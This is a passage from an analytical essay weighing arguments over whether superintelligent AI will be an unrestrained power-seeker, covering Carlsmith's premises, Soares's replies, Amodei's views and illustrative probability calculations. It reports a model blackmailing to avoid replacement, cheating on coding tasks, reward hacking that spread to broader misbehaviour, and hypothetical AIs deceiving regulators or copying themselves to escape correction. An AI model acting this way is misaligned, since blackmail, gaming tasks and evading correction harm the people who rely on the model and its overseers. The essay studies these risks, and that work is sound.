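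This comparison leaves out our experience with coworkers. We have met many people who shared food, and hardly any were poisoners. A chatbot is more like a shop assistant whose employer pays her to smile. We can't infer much from her smile about whether she likes us, but it's no evidence that she means us harm. We would learn more from how she behaves when nobody rewards her for being pleasant. Similarly, the most informative evidence about AI comes from situations that training didn't directly shape, such as long unsupervised tasks. That evidence now includes Claude's harmless work on 3SUM and its unintended actions on government websites.

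The pessimists also cite the misbehaviour of present systems. In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok. They say their theory predicts such behaviour, because it holds that AIs have alien drives that only partly overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues object that everything on the list is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and hate. They add that these behaviours are rare, and that models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released the models, noticed problems and fixed them.

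Whether the drives are alien may matter less than either side suggests. A commenter on the essay noted that a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous for everyone else, simply by wanting different things. Blackmail to avoid replacement is a very human act, but it clearly uses harmful means to reach an outcome, so it is some evidence of weak restraint whichever theory of its origin is right. If Yudkowsky and Soares treat the blackmail by present models as evidence about superintelligence, though, they can't also dismiss every instance of those models' good behaviour as noise.

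Another commenter defended the pessimists by saying that their argument is logical and doesn't need this sort of evidence. The commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until models are very capable, because a weaker model can't work out how to deceive its trainers, and complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial. This is a fair reason to take the danger seriously before anyone observes it. But the conclusion of a logical argument is no more certain than its premises, and the premise that capable systems lack restraint is an empirical one.

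Byrnes avoids the inconsistency by treating today's language models as "no evidence either way". He expects superintelligence to work so differently that comparing the two would be like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. He relies instead on the reinforcement learning agents and planning programs of the 2010s, which exploited any loophole in their instructions unless someone made a special effort to prevent it. This supports his view of such algorithms, but those systems learned nothing from human writing, so they can't show whether human motives survive when developers combine these algorithms with training on human text.

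Byrnes says this disagreement divides people who worry about AI. Those who put the chance of extinction between 5% and 50% mostly don't expect a ruthless superintelligence by default. His own group does, and considers even a 50% chance of survival wildly optimistic.

How much the good behaviour of present models should change a forecaster's view depends on what they expected to see. In an example with invented figures, a forecaster is 90% sure that superintelligence will lack restraint, and thinks models as friendly as today's would be 95% likely if restraint is going to last. If they think such models would be 85% likely even if restraint is going to disappear, their confidence should fall only to about 89%. If they put that second likelihood at 50%, their confidence should fall to about 83%.

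Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never committed to figures like these. By their account, the two did not foresee that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and said afterwards that their theory had always allowed for it. Someone who expected friendly models can fairly say that their arrival changes little, but anyone they surprised should have become less confident, even if the argument that first convinced them still seems sound.

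## Does the argument need every capable system to be consequentialist, or only one?

If the premise is that every mind able to solve hard problems chooses by consequences, a single exception refutes it. Defenders can fall back on the weaker claim that some developer will eventually build an unrestrained consequentialist. Critics would then have to show that nobody will build a dangerous one, or that the rest of the world could cope if somebody did, and pointing to a safe system would establish neither.

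In the early 2026 debate over Amodei's essay, a LessWrong commenter argued that if someone manages to build a powerful AI that doesn't seek power, somebody else can build a strictly more powerful one that does, probably with much less effort. Another participant thought this was a reasonable concern but a different argument from the one Amodei had criticised. Amodei was discussing what training does to an AI, while the commenter was now talking about what reckless people might build.

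The commenter's claim has some logic, because an unrestrained AI avoids Turner's alignment tax, the lower chance of success that comes with ruling out dangerous plans. But although somebody can build such an AI, it doesn't follow that anyone will, or that it would be powerful enough to defeat everybody else.

### From "some" to "most"

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* starts from the weaker premise that "at least some" superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. It counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically makes some states of the world more likely than others, a definition that includes people with inconsistent preferences. The second premise is that the outcomes these systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. The third is that if *most* superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

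The first premise uses "some" and the third uses "most", so the argument needs a step connecting them. A single system would be enough if it could destroy humanity quickly, either because it was far more capable than everyone else or because it had access to a sufficiently destructive technology. Otherwise, the number of systems with bad goals matters. AI Impacts also describes a slower route, in which AIs gradually gain control because their intelligence earns them more resources than people get. If only a few of the AIs had bad goals, the others would be gaining resources too.

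The argument also assumes that nobody makes any further special effort to reduce the risk. Even so, AI Impacts concludes only that the probability of catastrophe is "non-negligible".

### Carlsmith's six premises

Before writing the essays discussed earlier, Carlsmith (2021) assigned probabilities to the premises of an argument about "some" systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith deliberately avoids assuming that these systems maximise a utility function. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all the premises are about what happens by 2070.

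| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
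| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He asked readers not to put much weight on the exact number. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The claim that hard tasks require planning mainly affects the second premise. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power because he thinks these abilities will be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many tasks. He leaves a 20% chance that they won't be, perhaps because collections of specialised systems can do those tasks. Removing that doubt would raise his original overall estimate only from 5.1% to 6.4%. If we also assume that people can build systems that plan and understand power, the estimate is still only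 about 10%.

So Carlsmith could accept that capable AIs will be planners and still be very far from MIRI's 90%. Most of the difference comes from whether developers can make these planners safe, whether people use unsafe ones anyway, and whether anyone stops them.

Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's case still requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, with many kinds of agents seeking power to a catastrophic extreme. As worded, Carlsmith's argument requires less, because a few such agents might do enough damage. But if only a few agents seek power this way, each has to be more successful to cause the same catastrophe.

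### Would anyone build it?

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about chimpanzees to explain why people would be tempted to use a dangerous system. Scientists have engineered chimps that are much more intelligent than people. The chimps don't care about helping anyone, but for food and entertainment they will design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns. They would also seize power if that got them more food. The scientists keep them in a laboratory at first, but then a pandemic starts, and the chimps could produce a vaccine quickly. Carlsmith thinks somebody would use them, and that people who refused would lose elections and fall behind their business rivals.

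Competition makes this worse because a company that uses a risky AI keeps the profits, while everyone shares the danger. Each decision may add only a little risk, so it can seem reasonable to the person making it. If one company saves time by testing less, its rivals have a reason to do the same. As more companies and governments become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one will be careless or overconfident. Amodei worries most about the least responsible developers and believes that only legislation can deal with them.

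However, competition doesn't always produce dangerous products. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also gain by being first, yet regulation and legal liability have kept their safety standards from collapsing. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to about $20 billion in direct costs. Carlsmith says that if developers couldn't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, we should expect to see companies having trouble selling the robots rather than lots of dead cats.

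Customers may not want an unrestrained consequentialist either. AI Impacts gives the example of horses, which have some goals of their own but don't pursue any of them zealously. A horse that did would probably be worth less to its owner.

Competition therefore gives developers a reason to build useful AIs, but not necessarily unrestrained ones. It also favors unrestrained AIs when restraint makes an AI much less useful, or when buyers can't tell that an AI lacks it. An AI that deceives its owner is a bad product, but one that deceives regulators on its owner's behalf might sell well. Carlsmith is most concerned about AIs that behave well in every test and seek power only later, in situations the tests didn't cover. If developers can't detect such systems, even careful companies might release them.

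### What would stop it?

Governments, security teams and other AIs would try to stop a dangerous AI. Carlsmith calls these attempts "correction". Correction might be easy if a laboratory notices that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, but very hard if the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expects correction to fail, largely because of timing. He thinks people will die if alignment is too difficult to finish between the day the first team has a sufficiently capable AI and the day somebody else uses one, even if it isn't uniquely difficult. He also expects AI abilities to jump suddenly at some point, just as a million hours of work might achieve nothing useful if done by six-year-olds but something useful if done by fourteen-year-olds. An AI that was suddenly far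 ahead could win before anyone had built defences.

Carlsmith expects developers to spend years working with weaker systems that already show the real problem, and to learn from them. He and Soares also disagree about how people would react to a disaster short of extinction. Soares compares it to the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning, and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith imagines an AI that kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control, and thinks this could lead to worldwide bans on similar research. Soares partly agrees, but doubts such a disaster will happen, because few AIs would be capable enough to do that much harm but too weak to kill everyone.

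Timing also affects how to interpret the LessWrong commenter's claim. An unsafe AI that takes less effort to build than an equally powerful safe one may arrive first, when there are no comparable AIs to oppose it. If it arrives several years after the safe ones, it has to overcome them, and being slightly more powerful than any one of them may not be enough.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a simple model to examine how much safe AIs would help. Suppose, as an invented example, that any superintelligent AI has a 40% chance of being aligned (sharing human aims). If there is only one, people have a 40% chance of survival. If there are many, and each one's chance of being aligned is independent of the others, about 40% of them will be aligned. If they all bargain instead of fighting, people survive and get roughly 40% of the resources.

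Cappelen and colleagues then list reasons this might be too optimistic. The AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, or alignment might make an AI weaker and leave it in a poor position to bargain. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives an example of the second problem, in which a single rogue AI holds humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life. Safe AIs would have to prevent the rogue AI from building the weapon, because defeating that AI afterwards might be too late.

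Amodei also doubts that a balance of power among AIs will be enough. People differ enormously, but AI companies use similar training methods, which could fail in the same way at the same time. Training is so expensive that most of the world's AIs might be versions of a few models. AIs meant to defend against a dangerous one may therefore share its flaw and fail to stop it.

### Amodei's moderate version

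Amodei's own case for worry doesn't require AIs to be consequentialists. He observes that models pick up strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to finish longer tasks, and some will be destructive. A sufficiently powerful model could threaten humanity if one of its behaviours were coherent, persistent and destructive.

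He gives several examples of how this might happen. A model that has read many stories about AIs rebelling might come to expect that it will rebel too. Another might decide that people deserve extinction because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. A model might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals.

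One of Anthropic's experiments shows a mild form of this. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it must be a "bad person", and began misbehaving in other ways. When the researchers instead told it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments, the wider misbehaviour stopped. That misbehaviour doesn't seem to have come from calculating the benefits of power, since changing what cheating implied about Claude's character was enough to stop it.

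Amodei is also much less confident of catastrophe than the pessimists. He says that nobody has to tell one specific story or claim that it is certain, because a plausible combination of intelligence, persistence and poor control is dangerous enough. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

His argument still depends on how large "some" is. He doesn't estimate what fraction of behaviours will be both persistent and destructive, or how often other AIs and institutions would fail to contain them. Without those figures, his argument justifies serious precautions but can neither support nor rule out a forecast of 90%. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, similarly advises readers to treat such arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not to prove it or show that it is very likely.

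### How sure would a forecaster have to be?

An illustrative calculation shows how hard it is to get from "some" to 90%. Suppose a forecast rests on five independent premises, all of which must be true. A forecaster who is 90% sure of each premise can be only 59% sure of the conclusion. At 95% each, that rises to 77%. To reach 90%, the forecaster must be about 98% sure of each premise on average.

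That calculation treats the forecast as worthless if any premise fails, which is usually unfair. Suppose instead that someone is 70% sure that superintelligent AI will be consequentialist in the dangerous sense. They put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if it is and 20% if it isn't. The total is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725

or about 73%. With the other two figures unchanged, they would have to be 93% sure of the premise to reach 90%.

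The fallback seems to do better because it needs only one bad system. If ten projects each have a 30% chance of producing an unrestrained consequentialist, and the projects are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

This would be 97%, even if no particular project was likely to go wrong. But it is only the chance that such a system will exist. The chance of catastrophe also depends on how often such a system would defeat everyone else, including the AIs from projects that went well.

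The projects are also unlikely to be independent, since their developers read the same papers and use similar methods. Suppose the industry's common safety method has a 25% chance of failing, and each project has a 90% chance of producing a dangerous system if it fails and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each project's overall chance is still 30%, but the chance of at least one dangerous system falls to 74%. If all ten projects always succeed or fail together, it falls to 30%.

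Shared failures also remove the defenders, however. Suppose each dangerous system has a 10% chance of taking over while most of the others are safe, but that catastrophe is 95% likely when the common method fails and nearly all of them are dangerous. The results are:

| How the ten projects are related | At least one dangerous system | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 26% |
| Partly dependent on a common method | 74% | 31% |
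| All succeed or all fail | 30% | 28.5% |

With these figures, the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system varies greatly, while the chance of catastrophe stays between about a quarter and a third. Correlation makes it less likely that anybody builds a dangerous system, but leaves fewer safe AIs to help if somebody does.

A more pessimistic forecaster could reject the 10% as too low. If the projects are independent, the chance of catastrophe reaches 90% when each dangerous system has about a 69% chance of taking over. Soares might well accept a figure that high, given how easily he expects an advanced AI to win. But his confidence would then come from his views about weapons, speed and weak defences, not from the number of projects. If the projects all succeed or fail together, the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 30%, however powerful the systems are.

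A defender could also say that ten projects are too few. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider whether one system or group of systems will cause a disaster, and to forget how many people might eventually build one. He compares survival to winning a board game, in which humanity must not only avoid disaster this turn but also reach a position where nobody will later release an AI that disempowers everyone. This is a good reason to count more than ten projects, but whether the risk keeps adding up depends on how the defences change, because the hundredth project might face much better ones than the first.

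### Can the steps hide the danger?

Defenders object more generally to multiplying probabilities like this, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won the nomination.

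Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid but easy to misuse. People may not adjust their later estimates enough to account for the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably a better campaigner than anyone thought, so we should raise our estimate of his chance of surviving the fourth. People may also forget that there are other ways to reach the same result, or give every stage a moderate probability because that feels modest. Someone who assigns 50% to every stage gets 12.5% after three stages and about 1.6% after six, whatever the subject.

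Soares suspected that something like this had produced Carlsmith's 5%. When Carlsmith compressed his argument into three premises, Soares gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares then estimated all six premises of the full version and got 69%. He thought both results were too low and that he had probably made the same mistake.

Most of Soares's remaining hope came from the possibility that capable AI would take longer to arrive. Without the first premise, that people can build such systems by 2070, his three-premise version gives 90% and his six-premise version gives 81%. How the argument is divided can therefore change even a committed pessimist's estimate by nine percentage points.

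The objection weakens the calculation with five independent premises. If the premises are connected, a forecaster could be 92% sure of the first and 99.5% sure of each of the others given the earlier ones, for 90% overall. But the forecaster would then need to explain why the first premise makes the others almost certain. Carlsmith thinks a good argument should state any such common cause as a separate premise, so that people can judge how likely it is. His suggestions include a very rapid rise in AI abilities and a generally incompetent response by civilisation.

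Soares also used the method to estimate the chance of survival. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give only a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival requires all three, since an easy problem might not need such competent researchers. Harms similarly warned about arbitrary steps. If we divide the next century into years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each one, we get a 63% chance of extinction without having learned anything about AI.

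Splitting an event into many steps can make it look too unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses the opposite mistake of listing many routes to an event and making it look too likely. Byrnes makes a disjunctive argument when he describes two futures for language models that both end in ruthless AI. Such an argument is sound if the routes are realistic and cover most of the possibilities.

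Some routes to catastrophe don't involve an unrestrained consequentialist. Harms mentions people misusing an obedient superintelligence, and people gradually losing influence to AIs that outcompete them. Lifland puts the combined probability of Carlsmith's six premises at 30%, and the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI by 2070 at 35 to 40%, which gives some idea of how much routes outside those premises might add.

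In the earlier calculation, these routes would raise the 20% chance of catastrophe if the premise is false. A forecaster who was still only 70% sure of the premise would have to raise that conditional chance to about 78% to reach an overall 90% chance of catastrophe. That forecaster would expect catastrophe whether or not capable minds are consequentialist, and would need to defend the other routes separately.
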